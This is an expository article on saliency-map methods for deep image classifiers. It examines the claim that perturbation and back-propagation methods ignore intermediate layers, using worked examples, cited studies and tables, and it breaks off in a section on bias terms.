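# Intermediate representations in saliency explanations of deep networks: what input-level methods may miss, and how representation-based heatmaps work

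## What is a saliency map, and how do the usual methods compute one?

A saliency map, or heatmap, is a grid of scores laid over an image to explain a single prediction of a neural network rather than its general behaviour. Each score belongs to a pixel or a small patch and should indicate how much that part of the image mattered to the prediction, such as the label "Pomeranian" for a photograph of a dog. Researchers have made such maps for deep image classifiers since about 2013, mostly in one of two ways. Perturbation methods change part of the image and record what happens to the output. Back-propagation methods send a signal from the output backwards through the network to the pixels. Other methods build the map from the values that the network computes at its intermediate layers. In *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Du, Liu and Hu (2018) criticize the two older families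 for ignoring those layers.

### Inside one classifier

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network with eight layers. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of learned weights covering 7 by 7 pixels. The network slides each filter across the image two pixels at a time, and at each position it multiplies the pixels by the weights and adds up the products. The sums for each filter form a grid called a feature map, or channel, and each number in the grid is an activation. A high activation means that the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, is present at that spot.

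The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number with zero (ReLU(z) = max(z, 0)). Next, max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, again in steps of two, which leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55. Four more convolutional layers each process the previous layer's maps in much the same way. After the fifth layer, the network represents the image as 256 maps of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers.

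As the grids shrink, each unit depends on more of the image. A first-layer unit can respond only to its own 7-by-7 window, which is its receptive field. After the first pooling, the field is 11 pixels wide, because each pooled unit combines three neighbouring windows across, each shifted two pixels from the last. By layer 5, it covers a large part of the image. Deeper layers also respond to different patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found that layer 2 responded to corners and edges, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varying poses.

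The last three layers have no spatial grid. Two fully connected layers take the 9,216 numbers as one long list, and the final layer computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities that sum to one, so the probability of "Pomeranian" can rise just because the logit for "tennis ball" fell. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits instead of probabilities in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Many later experiments use the VGG networks, which Simonyan and Zisserman introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). These networks follow the same plan with 16 to 19 layers and 3-by-3 filters.

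A saliency map explains a trained network's prediction for an image x by giving each pixel x_i a number R_i for a chosen class c, with the network's weights held fixed. In most methods, a positive number indicates evidence for the class and a negative number indicates evidence against it. This definition doesn't specify what it means for a pixel to matter, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from that ambiguity.

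### Changing the image

To make their maps, Zeiler and Fergus placed a grey square over part of the image, ran the network, and recorded the probability of the correct class. They repeated this, moving the square each time, until it had covered every part of the image. A drop in the probability means the covered region mattered to the prediction. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball".

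During the same sweep, they tracked the layer 5 feature map that responded most strongly to the intact picture. On a photograph of a car, that map responded to text on the car, but the class probability fell most when the square covered a wheel. So a strong activation does not prove that the prediction depends on it.

An advantage of occlusion is that every score is a measured change in the output, but the method is slow. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) study a version that sets one pixel at a time to zero. On a 224-by-224 image, this takes 50,176 runs of the network. They also cite a perturbation method that can take hours for a single image. Occluding larger patches is faster but changes the heatmap. In their example, the heatmap focused on the main subject only when the patches were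 large, presumably because removing one pixel makes little difference while its neighbours remain.

These methods must also fill the removed region with something. An image network has no input value that means "nothing here", so it processes a grey square as part of the image. Du and colleagues give the example of a green patch, which may count as evidence for grass. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the patch with random pixel values, but this hardly removes the difficulty. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that a score may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

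Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced the travelling square with a mask that an optimiser learns. The mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep), and the optimiser searches for the mask that minimises

λ · Σ(1 − m) + f_c(Φ(x; m)),

where Φ(x; m) is the image after deletion and f_c is the network's probability for the class. The second term shrinks as the prediction collapses. The first charges a price λ for every deleted pixel, so the search should end with a small region whose removal is enough to sink the prediction. Deletion can mean a constant colour, random noise or heavy blur. The search takes 300 rounds, each of which needs a pass forwards and a pass backwards through the network.

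Without further constraints, this search tends to find masks that fool the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask had swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it had sharp-edged shapes in the sky but left the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi therefore learn a coarse 28 by 28 mask and enlarge it, penalise ragged outlines, randomly shift the image by a few pixels during the search, and prefer blur to the other replacements. These constraints rule out fine detail, so the smooth blobs in the published masks are partly due to the constraints and not only to the network.

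Two years later, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, objected that the formula combines a class score, an area and a smoothness penalty, which share no common unit, and that different weights on them yield different masks. They instead fix the area in advance, at steps from 5% to 80% of the image, and for each size find the region that best preserves the class score when the rest of the image is blurred. The explanation is the smallest region that keeps the score at its original level. Computing each mask takes 1,600 iterations.

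### Sending a signal back from the output

Networks are trained with back-propagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the output to find how a small change in each weight would alter the result. The same procedure can continue back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues run the image through the network, then use one backward pass to compute the derivative of the class logit with respect to every pixel value, w = ∂S_c/∂x. They plot the absolute value of this derivative, using the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the logit most.

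The gradient measures the output's sensitivity to each input, which can differ a good deal from that input's contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more capital if it goes into the second investment. But if someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the first. The method called gradient times input multiplies each gradient by its input, which gives exactly these contributions of $105,000 and $10,000, and it does the same for pixels. Fong and Vedaldi add that a linear classifier has the same plain gradient map for every image, so the map can hardly explain the output for a particular image.

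Both versions break down where the function goes flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is zero as well, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ (usually a black image) to the actual input:

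R_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral well enough.

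The baseline has the same problem as the grey square. With a black baseline, a black pixel has x_i − x′_i = 0 and receives no score, even if it belongs to a black cat. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its class to satisfy certain axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later papers gave counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under other sets of axioms.

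Another group of methods alters the rule by which the signal passes a ReLU on its way down. The ordinary gradient blocks the signal wherever the ReLU's input was negative during the forward run. The deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus used to visualise features, blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), by Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues, combines the two rules as guided back-propagation. Three made-up units show the difference:

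| Input to the ReLU | Signal from above | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

Guided back-propagation produces much sharper pictures, but they no longer show the gradient of anything the network computes. According to the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, the plain gradient passed a 2018 test of whether maps depend at all on the model and its training data, but guided back-propagation failed it.

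Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes shares of the score backward through the network instead of derivatives. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start by giving the output a relevance equal to the prediction. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed (activation times weight). If a unit has relevance 5 and its inputs contributed 6, 6 and −2, they receive 3, 3 and −1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation requirement, which many rules satisfy, so LRP is a family of methods. A common one, ε-LRP, avoids division by zero by adding a small number ε to the denominator, which is the sum of the contributions. Ancona and colleagues proved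 that ε-LRP gives the same result as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

They also tested which scores best predict the effect of removing pixels. On a network for handwritten digits, deleting the pixels ranked highest by occlusion lowered the output more at first, but from about 20 pixels onwards, deleting those ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered it more. They proved that none of these methods can be right for every group of pixels unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per pixel cannot represent interactions between pixels. Two maps can therefore disagree without either containing an error.

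Most of these techniques are at least a decade old, but several have stayed in use longer than the networks they were made for. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023; journal version 2024) still includes occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP in its comparison of widely used methods.

### Cutting the network at a layer

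The same arithmetic can be applied to a layer's activations instead of the pixels. Rao and colleagues write the network as f = f_explain ∘ f_pre, where f_pre turns the image into the activations of a chosen layer and f_explain turns those activations into a class score. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, one could cut after layer 5, so that f_pre outputs the 256 maps of 6 by 6 and f_explain consists of the three layers above. If f_pre leaves the image unchanged, f_explain is the whole network, and the methods are the ones just described.

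Each of these methods also works at a deeper layer. For the gradient method, backpropagation stops at that layer, and gradient times input becomes gradient times activation. Occlusion sets one of the 36 positions to zero in all 256 maps and reruns only f_explain, which takes 36 short runs instead of tens of thousands of long ones. LRP already computes relevance at every layer on its way back to the input. Fong and colleagues apply their masks to intermediate activations to find the channels that a classification needs. Integrated gradients can follow either a straight line between two sets of activations or, as *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) derives, the curve that the activations trace as the image moves from baseline to input.

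Summing the scores over all channels gives a 6-by-6 grid. Upsampling the grid to the size of the image makes each cell cover a square about 37 pixels wide. Each cell's receptive field is much wider than that, and the heatmap doesn't explain what f_pre did to the pixels. Class activation maps, covered in a later section, are coarse heatmaps of this kind.

Rao and colleagues expect maps from deep layers to line up better with objects, because the activations there represent higher-level features. How well a heatmap covers the labelled object is called localisation. This differs from faithfulness, which is how well the heatmap reflects what the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the case of a network that recognises a cabbage butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on. A faithful map would have to mark the leaf, which would lower its localisation score.

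## Who argues that these methods ignore the intermediate layers, and what exactly is claimed?

Du, Liu and colleagues (2018) make this argument in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, a conference paper that introduces a new heatmap method. They say that most existing methods, including perturbation and back-propagation, treat the network as a function f(x), examine how f changes near the given input, and give the highest scores to the features that change f most. Because this principle involves only the input and the output, they argue, such methods "usually ignore" the layers in between and so leave out much of the information there.

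The survey *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, by three of the same four people, repeats the sentence almost word for word but drops the "usually". Du and colleagues write that both families "ignore the intermediate layers of the [deep neural network] that might contain rich information". They state without qualification that the methods ignore these layers, but claim only that the layers "might" contain something useful. The claim also doesn't fit well with the survey's own classification, which counts back-propagation among the methods that explicitly use a network's internal structure.

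The survey then adds a third family, "investigation of deep representations", with two examples. One is the group's own guided feature inversion, which looks for the image regions that best reproduce a deep layer's activations. The other divides a recurrent network's prediction among the words of a text. That part of the survey omits class activation maps (CAM) and their extension Grad-CAM, but in the conference paper Du and colleagues credit both with using hidden layers. They object there only that the two methods combine a layer's channels "heuristically", whereas guided feature inversion optimises the combination. Their criticism about ignoring intermediate layers was therefore aimed only at input-level methods.

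Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) made a similar distinction the same year in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, a study of attacks on heatmaps. They sorted methods into those guided by back-propagation, perturbation, intermediate representations or a separately trained model. They used CAM as their example of a "representation-guided" method, and attributed the low noise and few artefacts in its maps to its use of deep representations.

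### Three claims in one argument

The argument combines three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. Intermediate layers hold information that would help to explain a prediction and that input-level methods leave out.
2. Input-level methods risk artefacts, because they probe the network with inputs unlike its training data.
3. Deep features act as a regulariser, meaning a constraint that rules out implausible solutions, so an explanation tied to them is cleaner and more faithful.

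A heatmap built from deep layers could mislead even if those layers contain a lot of useful information. A perturbation method could also avoid artefacts without reading any intermediate layer, by filling the removed region more realistically. Most of the evidence that Du and colleagues cite concerns the information in the layers, and comes from attempts to reconstruct images from activations and from studies of what single units respond to.

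### Reconstructing the image from a layer

Feature inversion takes the activations of one layer and searches for an image that would produce them. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent to minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λ · R(x),

where Φ(x) is the layer's response to the candidate image x, and Φ₀ is its response to the original. The penalty R discourages extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which are rare in photographs.

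They applied this to a copy of AlexNet, a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The first few layers were essentially an invertible code of the image. All the convolutional layers gave photographically faithful reconstructions, though these became fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contained parts like those in the original, but arranged differently. For instance, a picture of a flamingo produced several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the deepest layers capture only a sketch of the objects, which is evidently enough for classification.

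Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, got a different result with nearly the same network. For each layer, they trained a second network to predict the image from the activations. Because training minimises the squared pixel error, the output approximates the average of all natural images that could have produced those activations. It is therefore blurry where the activations leave the image undetermined. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, but even reconstructions from the final layer's 1,000 class scores had the right colours and the rough positions of large objects.

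Some of this could come from what the second network learned about how photographs usually look. In the same study, that network coloured grass and trees correctly from features computed on greyscale images. But this learning can't explain another test, in which a red apple was recoloured green and blue and the colour could still be recovered from the final layer.

Du and colleagues cite both inversion studies for the view that a network gradually filters out information irrelevant to its task, and that its fully connected layers discard the spatial layout. The second study supports only a weaker version of the claim about layout, since rough position survives to the end of the network. Either way, Du and colleagues' decision to use the last pooling layer seems reasonable, because the activations there still form a grid.

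A bigger problem is that information can be present in a layer without mattering to the prediction. When Dosovitskiy and Brox set the five highest class scores to zero, the reconstruction was barely worse, because most of the information about the image was in the small scores of classes that the network had not predicted. In *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, Gu and Tresp (2020) converted test images to greyscale and found no significant drop in the accuracy of AlexNet or VGG16. Colour does matter for some images, such as the apple, but the final layer seems to retain much more of it than most classifications need.

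Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, reconstructed images from single deep channels in four convolutional networks. The reconstructions kept the content of the whole scene rather than isolating one object or part, and differed mainly in texture, colour and emphasis. Shu then added up the channels that count towards the predicted class, and separately those that count against it. Both sums contained foreground and background. Only the signed total concentrated on the foreground, because much of the shared content cancelled out. If this is right, a deep channel on its own is a poor guide to what decided the class, and an explanation also needs the weights the classifier uses to combine the channels.

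### Units that respond to faces and objects

Du and colleagues rely on a well-known face detector to support the claim that deep layers respond to meaningful things. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that displays every activation of a network while it processes live video. The detector is one channel in the fifth convolutional layer, which responded to the faces of people, cats and lions despite changes in size, pose and lighting. The training data had no "face" class, so the network had presumably learned to detect faces because they help to identify other things. The channel is a 13-by-13 grid with the same layout as the image, so it also shows roughly where the face is.

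Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, looked for such detectors systematically. Their network had learned to tell apart 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any object labels. For each unit, crowdworkers looked at the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly, named their common theme, and marked any that didn't fit. Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 15 detected buildings, 9 people and 6 lamps, while 115 did not detect objects.

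Two further results suggest that the objects matter to the network's task. Objects useful for telling scenes apart tended to have their own units (a correlation of 0.84), more so than objects that were frequent in the data (0.54). Zhou and colleagues also removed annotated objects from pictures one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct class's score least, until the classification failed. The bed was among the last objects left in 87% of bedroom pictures. This is the study's most direct evidence that the network relies on objects, and it comes from perturbing the input.

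The same study measured how much of the image a deep unit depends on. In theory, a unit in the last pooling layer can respond to a square 195 pixels wide. In occlusion tests, the effective width averaged about 72 pixels. That is still nearly twice the width of one cell in a 6-by-6 heatmap, but enlarging such a grid to the size of the image is less crude than it would be if units depended on the full 195 pixels.

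But names like "face detector" can be misleading. Yosinski and colleagues describe another channel that responded most strongly to dog faces but also responded to flowers on a blanket. None of the nine training images that activated it most contained flowers, so judging the channel by those images alone would miss its response to flowers. The crowdworkers' labels have the same weakness because they also rest on the strongest responses.

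A single unit may also contribute very little to the prediction. In VGG16's first fully connected layer, Gu and Tresp raised the unit most often active for a class to one and a half times the layer's highest activation. On average, the probability of the class changed by about one millionth. Shifting the whole layer towards the class's typical activation pattern raised the probability by 0.19, while a shuffled version of this shift did almost nothing. They conclude that concepts correspond to directions across many units. Their layer has no spatial grid, so the result doesn't settle how much a face channel in a convolutional layer contributes. But a heatmap method that uses deep layers probably has to combine many channels.

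### What newer networks encode

Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers that every layer updates with information from the other patches. Deep semantic features also appear in these models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for which human annotators labelled 6,600 features, describes a fifth-layer feature that responds to the foreheads of different animals. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026), the images closest to a photograph of a dog shared its low-level features in early layers and mostly showed dogs of similar breeds in late layers. The exception was iGPT, whose late layers showed no clear semantic grouping.

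The most useful layer often comes before the last. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) studied a 12-layer transformer trained only to classify images. Sanghavi kept the network fixed and trained linear probes at each layer, which are simple models that predict a property from the layer's activations. One probe predicted whether a patch contained an object boundary, and another estimated the patch's distance from the camera.

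| Property | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries (average precision, higher is better) | 0.456 | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.617 |
| Depth (average error in metres, lower is better) | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The same network with random weights reached a precision of only about 0.60 for boundaries, so training must have produced most of what the middle layers encode. Sanghavi also interprets the results as a hierarchy, with depth peaking two to three layers after boundaries. There is little support for this in the measurements, since the depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8.

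Other work also finds useful information in the middle layers. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, for most of the models tested, these layers are best for decoding which parts of an image are figure and which are background. Probes on early layers made fair predictions on photographs but performed only at chance on synthetic shapes, so they had probably picked up superficial cues. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduces an image and video model from Meta, also finds that the model's best general-purpose representations are in intermediate layers.

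These results support the claim that intermediate layers hold information that is hard to find at the output. They are weaker support for using that information to explain a classification, since the final layers may discard it because the class doesn't depend on it. Sanghavi acknowledges that a probe shows only what information is present, and adds a causal test. Deleting the one direction in the activations that the depth probe reads raised the depth error by 49% to 165%, while deleting a random direction changed it by less than 1% on average at most layers. But the test measured the probe's depth estimates, not the predicted class, so it doesn't show whether the classifier uses depth.

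### Artefacts and the regulariser

The claim about artefacts is easiest to defend for perturbation methods, because they feed the network unnatural images. In the survey, Du and colleagues require more generally that an explanation reflect the model's behaviour under normal operating conditions. An explanation can fail by misdescribing the mechanism, or by accurately describing how the network reacts to nonsensical inputs it would never normally receive.

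The claim fits back-propagation less well. A plain gradient is computed on the original image, with nothing covered or replaced, although integrated gradients does run the network on darkened copies. In the conference paper, Du and colleagues instead object that gradient maps are blurry and may highlight background unrelated to the object. Highlighting the background is an error only if the network didn't use it. Their own method also runs the network on partly blurred images, so using an intermediate layer isn't enough to prevent artefacts, and any protection has to come from the regulariser.

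That regulariser restricts the mask that selects parts of the image. Du and colleagues build the mask as a weighted sum of a deep layer's channels, so for the network VGG-19 they have to find 512 weights rather than a value for each of 50,176 pixels. The resulting maps should be cleaner, because the channels are coarse and tend to respond to meaningful parts of the image, so their sum can hardly form the stray swirls that Fong and Vedaldi had to suppress with other constraints.

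A mask limited to smooth, object-like shapes will look like an object even if the network relied on a thin outline or a scattered texture, so a more object-like map is not necessarily more faithful to the network. The quantitative tests in the conference paper compare the maps with labelled objects, so they measure localisation rather than faithfulness.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that when they greatly weakened the penalty R, the search still produced images that very closely matched a layer's activations but barely resembled natural images. Agreement with a deep layer therefore doesn't guarantee a normal input, and the cleaner maps may come more from the mask's restricted shape than from this agreement. Comparing a mask built from channels with an equally coarse one that uses no deep features would help to separate these two explanations.

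## In what sense do perturbation and back-propagation ignore intermediate layers?

Taken literally, the charge is false. Perturbation methods run every altered image through the whole network, and back-propagation methods send their signal through each layer in turn. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the gradient of a ReLU network's score for class k as a product with one factor per layer:

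∂f_k/∂x = (W₁ᵀM₁)(W₂ᵀM₂) … (WₙᵀMₙ) v_k.

Here W_l holds the weights of layer l, and v_k selects the class. M_l has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is active on the image and a 0 for each inactive one. The gradient therefore depends on every layer's weights and on which units are active on the image.

However, the user sees only the final pixel gradient. The backward pass computes the derivative of the score with respect to each layer's activations, uses it to compute the derivative for the layer below, and then discards it. Many chains of matrices have the same product, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, so the user can't tell from the pixel gradient which chain produced it. Occlusion keeps even less, since it records only the network's output. The criticism by Du and colleagues would be fairer if it said that input-level methods use the intermediate layers without reporting what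 happens there.

### What a layer can add to the image

A network computes its activations from the image and nothing else. If h = Φ(x) is the list of activations at some layer, the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, gives

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; x)

for any property Y of the scene, where I is the information, in bits, that one quantity carries about another. A layer therefore can't hold a fact about the image that the pixels lack. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the same point about language models: the purpose of studying hidden states is to find out how the model organises existing information and whether it uses it.

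How a layer organises information can still make a large difference. Sanghavi's linear probe located object boundaries far better at layer 5 than at layer 0. Layer 5 had no extra information about the boundaries, but the network had rearranged the existing information so that a weighted sum could find them. A score for each pixel doesn't show this rearrangement. Claim (1) can hold only if the missing information is about the network's processing, not the picture.

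### Present in a layer, or used for the prediction

As Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions suggested, a layer may also hold information that the prediction doesn't depend on. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) tested for this in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from the activations just before the output, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until the probes were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

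| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word accuracy before deletion | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

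The probes could detect phrase boundaries well, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's predictions when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, so the model may use them slightly. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Across six properties, they found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much deleting it hurt predictions, although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

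*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on tasks that require a property, such as verb tense or the subject's grammatical number, with models trained on tasks that don't. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes and found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from its activations and what affects its answer. The network computes its answer from a class token, an extra list of numbers that it processes alongside the image patches. Huang and Chang trained probes to predict the count at each layer. They also used activation patching, which copies an activation from one image's run into another's and checks whether the answer changes.

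In the middle layers, probes did poorly at reading the count from patches containing objects. Yet when Huang and Chang took a square that appeared in two images and copied its activation from the image with two objects into the run on the image with one, the answer changed from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from the same patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations no longer changed the answer. The class token encoded the count by the middle layers but controlled the answer only in the last ones. The study covers one model and 20 pairs of simple images, and Huang and Chang call their explanation preliminary. Still, it is a clear case in which the layer where information was most readable was not the layer where that information drove the prediction.

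Interventions also need care. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that deletion tests whether a model needs some information, whereas patching tests whether that information is enough to produce the behaviour. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that deleting a single direction doesn't test whether the model needs the information. In the BERT study, erasing whether a word starts a phrase took 36 directions, even though this is a yes-or-no property. If Elazar and colleagues had deleted only one direction, BERT could still have used the information in the others.

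A probe's weights are also a poor guide to which features affect the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's activations into features and ranks them twice, by their weight in a probe and by the output's sensitivity to them. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output much more often than deleting the same number of features that ranked high only by probe weight.

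The distinction between what is present in a layer and what the network uses helps the case for input-level methods as much as it hurts it. Gradients and occlusion measure effects on the output, so they bear on whether the network uses a pixel, although they don't show how. A picture of a layer's activations shows what is present, but it is evidence about a prediction only when combined with a measure of how the later layers depend on those activations.

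### Two networks that compute the same function

A small example shows what input-level methods miss even when they make no error. Take two networks with two non-negative inputs and two hidden ReLU units each:

- Network A computes relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂).
- Network B computes relu(x₂ − x₁) + relu(x₁).

Both return the larger of the two inputs. In A, if x₁ is larger, the sum is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, and if x₂ is larger, it is 0 + x₂. The same reasoning works for B with the inputs swapped. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, they compare as follows:

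| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient with respect to (x₁, x₂) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Drop in output when x₁ becomes 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Drop in output when x₂ becomes 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden values | (2, 1) | (0, 3) |

Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) also gives both networks the same scores, 3 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In A, raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers the first hidden value by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, so its two effects on the output cancel. In B, x₂ feeds only the first hidden unit, which is off, so x₂ has no effect on any hidden value. The zero score for x₂ is correct for both networks, but it doesn't show this difference. Intervening on the hidden layer can tell the networks apart, since setting the second hidden value to zero lowers A's output to 2 and B's to 0.

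### Should the difference count?

Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions should not depend on how a network computes its output. Their principle of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give the same scores for any two networks whose outputs agree on all inputs. They reason that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, a definition that doesn't involve the network's internal computation. Gradients satisfy the principle because of the chain rule. If an input g affects the output f through a hidden quantity h, then ∂f/∂g = (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂g), so computing the gradient directly or through h gives the same result. Methods that replace derivatives with differences over larger steps lose this guarantee, because the chain rule doesn't generally hold for such differences.

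Their counterexample also uses the point (3, 1), with these two networks:

f = relu(relu(x₁) − 1 − relu(x₂)) and g = relu(relu(x₁ − 1) − relu(x₂)).

The inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are zero. At (3, 1) both outputs are 1, and integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for each network. If LRP divides the output among the units that feed the last ReLU and gives the constant −1 no share, its scores differ between the networks. In f those units contribute 3 and −1, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g they contribute 2 and −1, so the scores are 2 and −1. If the constant does receive a share, LRP gives 3 and −1 for both networks, the same as gradient times input. LRP's failure here therefore comes from its treatment of constants. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list two more methods that satisfy the principle. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input,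 and SHAP shares credit using a rule from game theory.

The principle is most convincing for people who receive a network's decisions. One example in the paper by Sundararajan and colleagues is a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. If two such networks gave every possible photograph the same grade, it would be odd for a doctor to get different reasons from each. The difference would come from the weights that training happened to produce, not from how the grade depends on the eye.

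Hidden values are also partly arbitrary. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it doubles its activation but leaves the network's output unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a test that changes a network's weights without changing its outputs, then checks whether decisions based on weight gradients, such as which weights to prune, stay the same. A heatmap of raw activations would fail a similar test, though multiplying each activation by its gradient removes this problem.

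The case for explaining the mechanism is strongest when someone plans to change the network or use it on new kinds of input. Networks A and B agree only on non-negative inputs. At (3, −1), A returns 4 and B returns 3, a difference that can't be predicted from their scores at (3, 1). Pruning the second hidden unit would also damage B more than A. Nobody can check whether a real image network agrees with another on all inputs, so understanding its mechanism may be the only way to anticipate how it will behave on untested inputs.

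Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network", but their method once helped them find a flaw in a network's design. In a model of molecules, several atoms received identical input-level scores despite having different neighbours. This made them suspect a flaw, but they had to inspect the architecture to find the cause, which was that the network didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

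The two positions are compatible because they are about explaining different things. Du and colleagues promise insight into the network's "decision-making process", so they aim to explain its mechanism. The zero score for x₂ in network A leaves out part of that mechanism, but it is all that someone needs if they only want to know whether the output depends on x₂.

### The share that belongs to the biases

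Networks A and B have no biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output, and it follows that gradient times input adds up exactly to the output. At (3, 1), the sum is 3 · 1 + 1 · 0 = 3. Most networks do have biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, obtain the general formula by treating each bias as an extra input:

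f(x; b) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b.

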